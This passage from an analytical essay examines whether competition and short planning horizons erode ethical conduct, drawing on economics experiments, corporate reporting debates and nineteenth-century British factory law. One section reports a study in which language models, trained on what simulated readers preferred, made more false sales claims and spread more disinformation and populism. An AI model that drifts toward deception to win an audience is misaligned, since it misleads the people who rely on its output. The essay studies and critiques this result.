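The critic also argued that competition reduces safety too far only when the harm falls on outsiders. Dafoe disagreed, and the game with two developers supports him. The table's figures for a cost of 100 include no harm to outsiders, yet both developers skip the review and end up worse off. Anything that raises one competitor's chance of winning lowers the other's, so together they put too much into winning.

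Dafoe describes competitive pressure as the amount by which a little more effort changes the chance of winning. Pressure by this measure is low in a lottery and for competitors who are hopelessly behind or far ahead. An industry with two evenly matched firms can therefore be under more pressure than one with twenty firms.

### Profits and principles

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, described how competition can lower ethical standards even when rivals aren't racing for a single prize. Shleifer, an economist at Harvard, assumed that business owners value behaving well and, as with most goods, choose more of it when they are richer. Suppose an honest importer makes £100,000 a year and could make £120,000 by bribing customs officers to reduce his duties. Then his rivals start paying bribes and cut their prices, and he has to match those prices. He now makes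 £30,000 if he stays honest and £50,000 if he pays bribes. He may give in, although his opinion of bribery hasn't changed and he could stay in business without it.

Competition spreads bribes that cut a firm's costs. A bribe for a permit the firm is already entitled to raises its costs, so the firm has a reason to complain to the police. Shleifer applied similar reasoning to child labour, executive pay, inflated company earnings and the commercial activities of universities. For example, firms that exaggerated their earnings during the technology bubble could use their overpriced shares to buy firms that had been more honest.

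He was sceptical about the usual remedies. Consumers may eventually turn against child labour, but in the short run most of them want cheaper shoes. Moral persuasion works best on a firm such as Nike, whose brand earns it enough to pay for better conduct, and least well in markets where no firm has profit to spare. Governments have trouble enforcing rules against practices that cut costs, especially where the state is weak.

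Shleifer nevertheless thought that competition probably improves ethical behaviour in the long run. It drives innovation and growth, and richer societies are more willing to pay for decent conduct, both as customers and through the laws they enforce. He also cited the economist Benjamin Friedman's argument that as people grow richer, their moral views become less tribal.

This is a serious argument for competition, and it fits harms that a society can stop once it is rich enough. It helps less with irreversible harms, because the wealth comes after the decision. Someone must also turn the willingness to pay into rules, and Shleifer himself expected firms under competitive pressure to resist or evade those rules.

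In a later model, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) dispute the claim that fiercer competition lowers standards. They find in *The Morality of Markets* that intense competition does not crowd out consequentialist ethics, meaning suppliers' concern for the results of their actions. Profitable suppliers behave much as they would have anyway. The exceptions are non-profits and unusually ethical suppliers, whose standards may fall and who may therefore need protection. If they are right, one can't infer from fierce competition that a market has low standards. Their result does not remove the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*, however, because suppliers in an ordinary market can make a living without coming first.

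Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, finds that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if the firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. The second protection may be weaker for new technologies, because their harms are often statistical and have no identifiable victim when the decision is made.

### Seminary students in a hurry

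Everyone in a model has time to calculate, but Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, studied people in a hurry. In December 1970 they asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to the next building and give a short talk, either about careers for seminary students or about the Good Samaritan, the traveller in the Bible who helps a wounded man after two religious officials pass him by. An assistant told some students that they were already late, told others to go straight over, and told the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

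Stanford SPARQ, a psychology centre, reports that 63 per cent of the students with time to spare stopped. Only about 10 per cent of those who thought they were late did. Whether a student was about to speak on the Good Samaritan made no significant difference.

The study is famous partly for that irony, which is its weakest result. Darley and Batson analysed only 40 students, too few to rule out a fairly large effect of the parable, and the psychologist Anthony Greenwald challenged their conclusion about the parable in 1975. The effect of hurry is better supported. A mistake in assigning students to groups put too many in the group with a middle level of hurry, but Darley and Batson note that this worked against their finding.

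None of the students had a rival, so the experiment suggests that time pressure alone can make people neglect a duty, whether the pressure comes from a competitor, an election or an arbitrary launch date. The late students were not simply callous, since people were waiting for them next door. Engineers who skip a safety review may feel the same loyalty to colleagues who depend on the launch.

### The price of a mouse

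The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested the effect of markets in an experiment published in *Science* in 2013. They gave participants a choice between €10 and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the experimenters bought and looked after every mouse a participant saved. About 46 per cent of those who decided alone took the money. Other participants bargained in pairs, one as buyer and one as seller, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. About 72 per cent of these sellers accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, 76 per cent of sellers did, according to Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*.

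Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values. Breyer and Weimann (2013) replied within months, in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, that this conclusion was unfounded and that the results supported the opposite one.

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) found a more specific problem with Falk and Szech's comparison. People who decided alone did so once, while the traders bargained over ten rounds, and Falk and Szech used the lowest price each seller would accept in any round. Even without a market, someone with a 10 per cent chance of giving in each time has a 65 per cent chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds.

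Bartling and colleagues compared people who decided in a market with people who decided outside one, and people who decided once with people who decided ten times. Participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves, or let the experimenters donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. In a separate group of 62, all but one expected most people to call taking the money inappropriate. The study reproduced the main difference Falk and Szech had found, but it came from repeating the decision, not from the market.

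Their result weakens the case against markets, but it offers little reassurance. If a board considers a dangerous product every quarter, the directors who object have to win every vote to block it. Falk and Szech's sellers also had only one mouse each to sell, whereas in many real markets a single willing supplier can serve all the customers whom the others turn away.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

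*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) examines how much such results depend on the design of the experiment. The organisers invited other researchers to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour, and 95 teams submitted designs. The organisers chose 50 at random, and 45 of those teams produced a working experiment. In January 2022, 18,123 people took part online, about 400 in each experiment.

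In one experiment, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and some could earn a bonus by claiming more than a rival. In another, some participants competed for £10 at a dull task with sliders on a screen. Everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations, less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect. A random competitor would have behaved worse than a random person from the control group about 52 times in 100. Four of the experiments gave strong evidence of harm, and one gave strong evidence of improvement. The average effect was less clear in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly.

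Huber and colleagues calculate that one randomly chosen design could easily have given any result from −0.48 to 0.31, from a moderate harm to a modest benefit. This matters both for critics of competition who rely on the mouse experiment and for anyone who relies on a single study with a more positive result.

The average may hide a stronger effect on some people. One of the teams reported in The Conversation (2023) that people who had lost a guessing game became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while winners did not change. The analysis was exploratory, and the team had not yet replicated it. The result resembles the one in *Racing to the Precipice* that weak teams take the greatest risks, though those teams take risks to win, and the people in the experiment had already lost.

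### Language models competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran a competition in which two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a text, and 20 simulated readers, all played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most readers preferred. In one variant, the models also learned to predict the readers' reasons.

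A further model checked the results for false or harmful content. These are the percentages of texts that it flagged before and after training with the readers' reasons:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
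| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten figures rose, although the models were instructed to be truthful. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. The trained models also won more often. Human readers preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

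The headline figures sound more dramatic than the changes they describe. Qwen's 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation was a rise from about 1.7 false posts in 100 to 4.8. In their abstract, El and Zou also present Llama's gain in votes alongside Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism, although these results come from different models. Some of the changes could be due to chance. In two of the three rounds of checking, the trained and untrained Llama made false sales claims equally often.

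El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, income and education instead of a short biography. False sales claims and populism rose again, but campaign disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

With those reservations, this is a good example of selection without anticipation. Nobody decided that the models should lie, but readers preferred certain texts, some of which were false, and training made the models produce more like them. A company that trained models this way could end up with a deceptive product without ever having a discussion in which someone might have objected.

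But the simulated readers could not look anything up or remember who had misled them. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers might punish false claims. Companies can also intervene. OpenAI's system blocked El and Zou from training one of the company's models on campaign material, though not on sales pitches or social media posts.

### From volunteers to boards and cabinets

These experiments can show that a pressure affects ordinary people, but not how strongly it affects a board or a cabinet. Directors and ministers have lawyers, minutes and colleagues who may object, which should make them more careful than a student alone in an alley. But they have far more to lose than £10, and most of them got their jobs by winning contests. They also know their rivals, whereas, as Huber and colleagues point out, the volunteers in the 45 experiments competed with strangers and may have cared less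 about the outcome.

The experiments also measure something narrower than ethical deliberation. Most people already know that it is wrong to lie about a puzzle score, whereas a cabinet considering a new technology often has to find out whether using it would be wrong. Darley and Batson came closest to studying this, because they tried to distinguish students who had not noticed that the man might need help from those who noticed and walked on. Ministers may sign the same order in either situation, but better information would help only those who had not seen the problem.

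Even a small effect can matter if one reckless decision is enough to cause the harm. Suppose each of ten companies has a 5 per cent chance of skipping an essential review in a given year, and competition raises it to 6 per cent. The chance that at least one skips the review then rises from 40 to 46 per cent. With only two companies, and without the added competition, that chance would be about 10 per cent, so the number of companies able to cause the harm can matter more than how much competitive pressure each one faces.

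## Whether firms and governments look only to the short run

Looking at profits as well as harms is one way to test the short-horizon explanation, because people who ignore the distant future should pass up distant profits too.

### Discounting

Companies and finance ministries compare amounts in different years by discounting, which means reducing each amount by a fixed rate for every year until it arrives. At an annual discount rate r, a harm H that occurs in t years has a present value of H/(1 + r)^t. Suppose a product will do 100 worth of harm in 20 years. The present value of that harm is about 55 at a rate of 3 per cent and about 6 at 15 per cent. If a precaution that costs 20 now would prevent the harm, a company that discounts at 3 per cent should pay for it and one that discounts at 15 per cent should not. The break-even rate is about 8.4 per cent.

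Companies do use high discount rates. In the early 1990s, the economists James Poterba and Lawrence Summers surveyed the chief executives of large American firms, who on average required a return of 12.2 per cent a year after inflation from a new investment. Discounted at that rate, the harm has a weight of 10.

Some discounting is sensible. Anyone who puts aside 55 today at 3 per cent will have 100 in 20 years, enough to pay for the damage. But this justifies doing nothing now only if somebody does put the money aside and money can repair the damage. People also discount out of impatience, which is hard to defend when someone else will suffer the harm. In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern allowed almost nothing for impatience and discounted at about 1.4 per cent. At that rate, the harm would have a weight of 76.

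A manager who will leave in two years may not discount at all in this sense. He may count the first two years in full and ignore the rest, in which case he would ignore a later harm of any size. A company that discounts steeply should still take notice of a catastrophe if it expects to bear the loss. Even at 15 per cent, a harm of 1,600 in 20 years still weighs about 98.

### What managers admit and what companies do

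The best-known evidence of short horizons in business comes from managers. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. They found that 78 per cent of the executives in their sample would sacrifice long-term value to make earnings look smoother. Most preferred cutting or delaying real activity to using the discretion that accounting rules allow, even when the cuts might do lasting damage.

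About 55 per cent would also hold back a new project to meet an earnings target. In their 2004 working paper, Graham and colleagues described this as avoiding a very profitable project, but in the published version they described it more mildly, as delaying a project at a small sacrifice in value. The answers also concern hypothetical choices. Still, it is striking that so many executives would admit to acting against the shareholders whose interests they are supposed to serve.

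In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), the economists John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist matched American companies listed on the stock market with private companies of similar size in the same industries. The listed companies invested substantially less, and raised their investment less when their opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news, as one would expect if managers feared disappointing the market.

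Naomi Feldman and colleagues later found the opposite using a representative sample of US corporate tax returns. Listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, especially in research and development. Companies also shifted their investment towards research after listing and away from it after going private. Research usually takes years to produce returns, so this is hard to reconcile with the idea that stock markets discourage long-term investment. The studies may disagree partly because of their samples, since private companies vary greatly and most are hard to observe.

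Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubts that short-term thinking is a general problem among American companies. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he points out that critics have complained of it since around 1980. If they had been right, decades of neglected investment should have reduced American profits by then, but profits were close to record levels. Venture capitalists should also have earned exceptional returns by funding the good long-term projects that listed companies turned down, but since the late 1990s they mostly have not.

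Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, notes that investors have put very high values on companies such as Amazon, whose profits were small or far off for years. He argues in *Missing the Target* (2022) that people often blame short-term thinking for pollution and other damage by companies, when the actual cause is that the harm falls on others.

Kaplan's argument is weaker if high profits come from market power, because a company that faces little competition can underinvest and still do well. His evidence also concerns only whether short-termism hurts shareholders, not whether it hurts anyone else.

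### Quarterly or half-yearly reports

The same dispute is now part of American policy. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, proposed in *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) to let listed companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones. They would still publish an annual report. Comments closed on 6 July. It was still a proposal in late November, when the law firm A&O Shearman said in *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) that final rules on the agency's main reforms were likely in early 2027.

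Supporters of the change have different reasons. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that President Trump wants to reduce short-termism, while Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, wants to let companies and investors choose. The SEC estimates that half-yearly reporting would save a company about $198,000 a year.

FCLTGlobal, a non-profit that promotes long-term investment, supports the proposal. It cites a 2023 study of Japan in which managers who had to report quarterly cut research spending. It also cites McKinsey's finding that revenues grew 47 per cent more at long-term oriented companies than at others between 2001 and 2014. McKinsey's finding is weak evidence, because successful companies can more easily wait for returns.

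The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), a research group with members from finance, business and universities, opposes the change. Its main evidence comes from Britain, which stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014. Suhas Nallareddy and colleagues compared companies that stopped publishing them with companies that continued, and found no significant increase in capital or research spending among those that stopped. But about 91 per cent of British companies were still reporting quarterly at the end of 2015, according to the Cato Institute, and those that stopped had chosen to. The British evidence therefore can't rule out an effect on companies that want to stop but are afraid to be first.

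The two sides also interpret the same studies differently. FCLTGlobal cites European research by Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues as showing that companies under quarterly reporting manipulated their operations, and performed better briefly and then worse. The Committee accepts that managers chased quarterly targets, but says the research did not find that this damaged long-term value. Arthur Kraft and colleagues found that, between 1950 and 1970, American companies invested less in fixed assets after they had to report more often. The Committee replies that closer scrutiny stopped managers from pursuing growth for their own benefit. We cannot tell from a fall in total investment alone whether managers have become shortsighted or have stopped wasting money.

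In a January 2026 survey of investment analysts and portfolio managers, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 62 per cent opposed replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones. Their opposition is not surprising, because they would lose free information. The Committee also argues that less frequent reports would give insiders a greater advantage over ordinary investors.

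Even FCLTGlobal thinks that quarterly reports matter less than earnings guidance, which is companies' voluntary forecasts of their own results. Companies have already cut back on guidance without a new rule. Nearly half of large listed American companies issued quarterly forecasts of earnings per share in 2004, and about 21 per cent did in 2024. Reporting every six months instead of every three might help a manager who is tempted to postpone maintenance until the next quarter, but it is unlikely to make a board think about a harm 20 years away.

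### Voters and disasters

Elections could make politicians focus on the short run in the same way. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. If they are right, presidents have an electoral incentive to spend on relief rather than preparedness.

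The size of that return is uncertain. In 2017 the National Institute of Building Sciences estimated that federal grants for reducing disaster damage saved $6 for each dollar spent. The estimates cover different programmes, but even the lower one suggests that governments are passing up an unusually good investment.

Sean Gailmard and John Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) questions whether voters are shortsighted. In its model, voters care about the future but can't easily tell whether a politician is funding a sea wall because the danger is real or because a friend will get the contract. After a flood, anyone can see that the victims need help. If the model is right, better information about risks might do more good than persuading voters to be patient.

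Governments sometimes impose costs on voters for distant benefits. In 1997 Canada's federal government and most of its provinces agreed to raise contributions to the public pension plan from about 6 per cent of covered earnings to 9.9 per cent by 2003, so that the plan could pay pensions decades later. Voters re-elected the federal government in 2000. The workers who paid the higher contributions expected to draw the pensions themselves, which probably made the increase easier to accept than a similar sacrifice for strangers.

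### The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a commissioner to advise them and review their work. Public bodies must normally follow the commissioner's recommendations or publish their reasons for not doing so, but the commissioner can't veto a decision or fine anybody.

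The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway around Newport that was expected to cost well over £1 billion. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road although the inspector who held the public inquiry had recommended it. Howe's supporters count this as a success for the Act. The Act's contribution is hard to judge because Drakeford cited the cost as well as the damage to the environment.

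Official assessments of the Act have been mixed. In 2020 the Auditor General for Wales found that public bodies were changing how they worked but needed to do much more. The following year, a committee of the Welsh parliament blamed slow progress partly on short-term funding and weak leadership. In 2025 the Auditor General found good examples but concluded that the Act was not driving the system-wide change it was meant to. Campaigners have also found the Act hard to enforce. When they tried to use it against a school closure in 2019, a High Court judge considered its duties too general to support their case.

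Israel gave its own commissioner for future generations more leverage. From 2001 he could ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which in practice could delay the bill. Members of parliament complained about the interference and did not replace him when his term ended in 2006. An office that can delay decisions meets the definition of ethical deliberation better than one that can only advise, but the politicians it frustrates may be able to abolish it.

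### Spending on AI

Companies that cared only about their next results would not be building AI data centres on the present scale. In its letter on reporting, the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation cites an estimate by the investment firm Bridgewater that big technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026. Plans have grown since then. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies, all of which publish quarterly results, planned 77 per cent more capital spending than in the previous year.

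The spending does not prove that the companies are especially patient. Part of it meets demand from customers who are already paying, and many of the chips will be out of date within several years. A company can also discount future returns steeply and still invest if it expects a large enough gain. At a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, spending 100 today makes sense if it brings in at least 201 in five years or 405 in ten.

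Fear of rivals is another reason a company may look further ahead for profits. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told investors in 2024 that the risk of investing too little was much greater than the risk of investing too much.

But this much spending suggests that the same managers can think beyond the next quarter. They employ people to forecast electricity supply and computing demand years ahead. If they neglect harms expected over the same period, a short planning horizon can't be the reason.

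### The future or other people

Companies might instead neglect harms because those harms fall on others. The table compares what a company would do about four kinds of harm if its only fault were short-term thinking with what it would do if its only fault were indifference to outsiders.

| Who suffers, and when | Short horizon only | Indifference to outsiders only |
|---|---|---|
| The company, soon | Acts | Acts |
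| The company, in 20 years | Neglects it | Acts |
| Outsiders, soon | Acts | Neglects it |
| Outsiders, in 20 years | Neglects it | Neglects it |

People who accuse companies of short-termism usually have in mind harms to outsiders in the distant future, but those harms fit both explanations. The cases in the middle two rows help to tell the explanations apart. The executives in Graham and colleagues' study, who would damage their own companies to meet a target, support the short-horizon explanation. So do the voters in Healy and Malhotra's study, if they are in fact shortsighted, because many who undervalue preparedness will suffer in the next flood. Investment in AI counts against the short-horizon explanation. A factory that poisons a river to save money supports the other explanation, since people downstream may fall ill the same week.

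Indifference to outsiders probably explains more of the neglect of very large harms than discounting does. Discounting at 15 per cent a year divides a harm 20 years away by about 16, which is not enough to make a catastrophe negligible. Limited liability can have a much larger effect, because shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. If a company worth £10 billion causes £1,000 billion of damage, other people bear at least 99 per cent of the loss, even if it happens tomorrow.

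Delay still matters, because harm that a company would otherwise have borne itself can fall on other people instead. By the time the damage appears, the manager may have retired, the shareholders may have sold their shares and the company may no longer exist. The victims may be too young to vote now, or not yet born.

Since 1977, American law has required coal companies to post a bond before they start a surface mine, and they get the money back only after they restore the land. The bond makes the company bear today a cost that would otherwise have fallen on the neighbours in 20 years. But regulators have often set the bonds too low, and they can require a bond only against damage that they have foreseen and can price.

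## Factory labour and match making, 1802 to 1912

British factories are a good test of the rivalry explanation. Many firms sold nearly identical goods, the harm to workers appeared within a few years, and both the owners and their critics had to justify their positions to Parliament. Match making came later and is a simpler case because most of the harm came from one poisonous ingredient, for which chemists eventually found substitutes.

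### Children in the mills

Many of the first cotton mills stood beside rivers in valleys where few people lived. Their owners took pauper children from the parishes as apprentices, and housed, fed and clothed them. Once steam engines spread in the early nineteenth century, owners could build in towns and hire children from their parents instead. Hutchins and Harrison report in *A History of Factory Legislation* (1911) that Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner and member of Parliament, told a committee that children of seven often worked 13 or 14 hours a day. The usual day in Manchester was still 14 hours in 1825. On three or four days a week children also cleaned the machines during meal breaks, and ate what they could while cotton dust fell on them.

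Charles Turner Thackrah, a Leeds doctor, described in 1831 how the working day had grown longer. Workers used to have an hour for dinner, until one large manufacturer with urgent orders asked his workers to come back five minutes early. Other mills promptly did the same, and five minutes became ten. Owners then found that people could eat breakfast while they worked. This made the cloth cheaper, and every firm that wanted to match the new price had to do the same. Thackrah thought most of the employers he had met were humane men who barely noticed what they were doing.

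This is a gradual race to the bottom, but competition between mills did not create child labour. In 1801 a court sentenced a man named Jouvaux to twelve months' hard labour for abusing his apprentices, sixteen children who did embroidery by hand and shared two beds. Jouvaux was destitute, and could run a business only because the parish supplied workers he did not have to pay. The judge said that if a trade could not do without such treatment, people should give it up. Weavers who worked at home often drove their own children as hard as any mill did. Hutchins and Harrison conclude that the factories inherited an existing disregard for children.

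### The Acts and their enforcement

Parliament passed more than a dozen laws on factory work in these years. These five mark the main changes:

| Act | Covered | Main limits | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices in cotton and woollen mills | 12 hours' work a day; an end to night work | Unpaid visitors chosen by magistrates |
| 1819 | Children in cotton mills | No work under 9; 12 hours a day under 16 | Magistrates |
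| 1833 | Children and youths in most textile mills | No work under 9, except in silk; about 8 hours a day under 13; 12 hours under 18 | Four paid inspectors |
| 1847 | Women, and youths under 18, in textile mills | 10 hours a day | Paid inspectors |
| 1864 | Potteries, match works and four other trades | The textile rules, with cleaning and ventilation | Paid inspectors |

The 1802 Act began with Peel, who admitted that his own factories were badly run and that he had no time to fix them. Some magistrates inspected conscientiously, but in some districts nobody knew the Act existed. The Act's limit on hours applied only to apprentices, so it did nothing for the growing number of children whom owners hired from their parents.

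The 1819 Act was a weak version of a bill drafted by Robert Owen, who managed the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland. Parliament rejected Owen's proposals for a minimum age of ten, a limit of ten and a half hours a day for everyone under 18, and paid inspectors. Later Acts suggest why magistrates enforced the law poorly. In 1825 Parliament had to bar mill owners, and their fathers and sons, from hearing complaints, and in 1831 it added their brothers. Over the same period it cut the time for making a complaint from three months to three weeks. Marx remarks in *Capital Volume One* that Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 without voting a penny to carry them out.

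The inspectors appointed under the 1833 Act did not depend on local mill owners for their living, and they could enter a mill without waiting for a child or parent to complain. Their regular published reports gave reformers evidence that did not come from either side of the dispute. Inspectors also mattered to employers who were willing to obey the law, because it helped them against their rivals only if they believed that their rivals would have to obey it too. Before 1833 they had little reason to believe that.

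Four inspectors could not watch thousands of mills, and owners soon found a way round the law. The 1833 Act allowed mills to employ young people at any time between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night, as long as each stayed within their own limit. Owners could move children in and out of work at different times, which made it almost impossible for an inspector to add up anyone's hours. The same trick weakened the Ten Hours Act of 1847. In 1850 Parliament fixed a single working day for women and young people, normally from six to six with an hour and a half for meals, and in exchange slightly raised the limit on their hours. It extended the fixed day to children in 1853. Anyone who found them working outside those hours then knew that the owner was breaking the law.

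### The potters' petition

In the early 1860s the Acts still did not apply to the Staffordshire potteries, where about 180 works stood close together. Hansard's *bill 55 second reading* records the figures that the minister, Henry Bruce, gave in the Commons debate on the 1864 Act. Some 11,000 children and young people worked in the potteries, about 4,500 of them under 13. Many turned a potter's wheel by hand all day. Others carried wet plates into drying rooms that were often between 120 and 130 degrees Fahrenheit, and a doctor measured 148 in one.

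In 1862 or early 1863, 26 of the leading pottery firms, including Wedgwood and Minton, sent a memorial to the Home Secretary. They wrote that working so young stunted children's growth, encouraged tuberculosis, deformed the spine and kept the children ignorant. They deplored these evils but thought it would "not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement" between manufacturers, because "a portion only of the employers could be brought to consent" to one. They therefore believed that the trade needed a law. The Children's Employment Commission, which was investigating trades outside the Factory Acts, printed the memorial in its first report in 1863.

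Marx quotes the memorial in a footnote to his chapter on the working day. In the main text he argues that capital takes no account of workers' health unless society compels it to. He says this is true even if the individual capitalist is a good man, because free competition imposes "external coercive laws having power over every individual capitalist". The potters are his example. But the footnote's statement that competition prevented them from limiting children's hours is Marx's own wording, and he leaves out the clause in which the owners gave their reason.

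The missing clause does not mention competition. Marx's reading is still natural, because the owners wanted a rule for everyone and expected some rivals to refuse a voluntary one, which is a coordination problem like the one in the game with two developers. But the owners did not say that a firm acting alone would have lost customers, let alone gone bankrupt.

Another reason, according to a September 1863 article in Once a Week, was that the masters could not control the workmen under whom the children served. Bruce told the Commons that these men were the boys' employers, and generally treated them less humanely than the masters would have. Many of the men drank or stayed at home on Monday and Tuesday, then kept the children late for the rest of the week to make up the time. The manufacturers said that they risked a disturbance if they tried to stop this, and that losing one group of workmen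 would halt the whole works.

Rivalry between firms only partly explains the owners' fear of their workmen. A skilled potter who disliked one master's rules could presumably find work with a laxer master nearby, so firms were competing for workmen as well as customers, and a law would have helped with both. But even a pottery with no rivals would have faced the problem of a strike.

The memorial also did not represent the views of the whole trade. Viscount Ingestre, who represented North Staffordshire, said the petitioners wanted to keep children under ten out of the potteries altogether. The government's bill instead extended the half-time system, under which children as young as eight could work part of the day if they spent another part at school. Ingestre wanted a select committee to examine the bill first, and The Spectator accused him of trying to defeat the most useful part of the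 measure. Parliament passed the bill in July 1864. Three years later a manufacturer wrote that nineteen-twentieths of the earthenware makers, himself included, had at first opposed the Act, and that the same proportion would now be unwilling to give it up.

His fractions were a guess, but they suggest that the potteries were not a simple coordination problem. If nearly all the owners had wanted joint restraint and lacked only a way to enforce it, they would have welcomed the Act from the start. It seems more likely that 26 firms wanted the Act and most of the others expected it to cost them more than it did.

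Another of Marx's examples shows how a voluntary agreement could fail. When raw cotton became expensive, cotton manufacturers in Blackburn agreed to shorten working hours for a fixed period ending in November 1871. The richer firms used the fall in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small firms wanted the law to bind these competitors, so they urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

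### What shorter hours cost

The pressure on mill owners depended on how much a careful owner would have lost. Owen thought he would lose very little. He told Peel's committee that he employed no children under ten and had cut the working day at New Lanark from 11¾ hours to 10¾. Output had dropped slightly and then recovered month by month, and he expected the yarn to be as cheap as before by the end of the year. Rested workers broke fewer threads and started more promptly, though the machines ran no faster.

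Owen's mills were profitable, and he became famous for running them humanely. They were also among the largest in Britain and had cheap water power. Some of his partners disliked his spending on schools and housing, so in 1813 he found new ones, including the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who agreed to a return of 5 per cent a year. New Lanark therefore shows that a strong firm could exercise restraint when its owners accepted modest returns, but it is weaker evidence about what a small mill with debts could do.

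Owen once called a meeting of textile manufacturers in Glasgow. They eagerly agreed to his proposal to ask the government to abolish the duty on raw cotton, but refused to ask for a law requiring shorter hours and better conditions, even though it would have bound all of them equally. If Owen was right about the cost, competition was not their reason for refusing.

The economist Nassau Senior argued against shortening the factory day in his *Letters on the Factory Act* (1837). He imagined a mill that ran for eleven and a half hours a day and sold £115,000 worth of goods a year. Each half-hour of the day produced one twenty-third of the total, or £5,000. By his reckoning, the first twenty half-hours replaced the owner's capital, the next one paid for wear and tear, and the last two produced the net profit. He concluded that a law shortening the day by one hour would eliminate the net profit.

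The mistake is easier to see in a smaller mill. Suppose its annual accounts look like this, and that it sells everything it makes at the same price:

| | 11½ hours a day | 10½ hours, same daily wage | 10½ hours, same hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | £23,000 | £21,000 | £21,000 |
| Raw cotton | £11,500 | £10,500 | £10,500 |
| Wages | £4,600 | £4,600 | £4,200 |
| Building, machines and other fixed costs | £4,900 | £4,900 | £4,900 |
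| Profit | £2,000 | £1,000 | £1,400 |

The last hour only appears to earn all the profit, because an hour's production happens to sell for the same amount, £2,000. A mill that stops an hour earlier also uses less cotton, so its profit falls by half if it pays the same wages for the shorter day, and by 30 per cent if wages fall with the hours. The loss would be smaller still if workers made up some of the output, as Owen said his did, or if all mills produced less and the price rose.

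These are serious losses for an owner who acts alone, though far from the ruin that Senior predicted. Opponents of regulation made similar claims in Parliament. According to Hansard, one member told the Commons in 1836 that a ten-hour law would amount to a tax of twopence a pound on raw cotton.

The cotton industry went on growing after the Ten Hours Act, which shows that Senior was wrong about the industry as a whole. The growth doesn't prove that the Act cost nothing, since trade was expanding and machines were improving at the same time. In 1864, Bruce told the Commons that he believed every member who had opposed the first Acts now admitted his error. The Conservative Charles Adderley agreed that the strongest opponents had entirely recanted, and said the law protected good manufacturers against bad ones.

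Owners who believed Senior were under real pressure even though his calculations were wrong. In the terms used earlier, this pressure came more from anticipation than from selection. Many of them refused to try shorter hours because they expected to be ruined, so they never found out how much the change would have cost.

### Large mills against small ones

Some economic historians doubt that conscience had much to do with the Acts. Howard Marvel argued in *Factory Regulation* (1977) that the 1833 Act served the owners of large steam-powered mills by raising the costs of their smaller, water-powered rivals. Water mills stopped when rivers ran low and had to work long hours later to catch up, so limits on the working day hurt them more than they hurt steam mills, which could run regularly all year. Small mills also tended to rely more on children.

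There is evidence for this motive. Hutchins and Harrison, who admired the Acts, say that the large manufacturers seem to have asked for one of the stricter rules of 1831, which required the owner of a mill that ran its machines at night to prove that he had not employed anyone under age. Public opinion had already pushed the large firms towards a twelve-hour day, and they wanted to stop their smaller neighbours from working longer. But Marvel's account can't explain everything. Many manufacturers fought the bills of the early 1830s, and the popular campaign behind those bills was for a ten-hour day, which few large owners supported. Soon after the 1819 Act, Parliament had also relaxed it for water mills, letting them make up time lost when the water failed.

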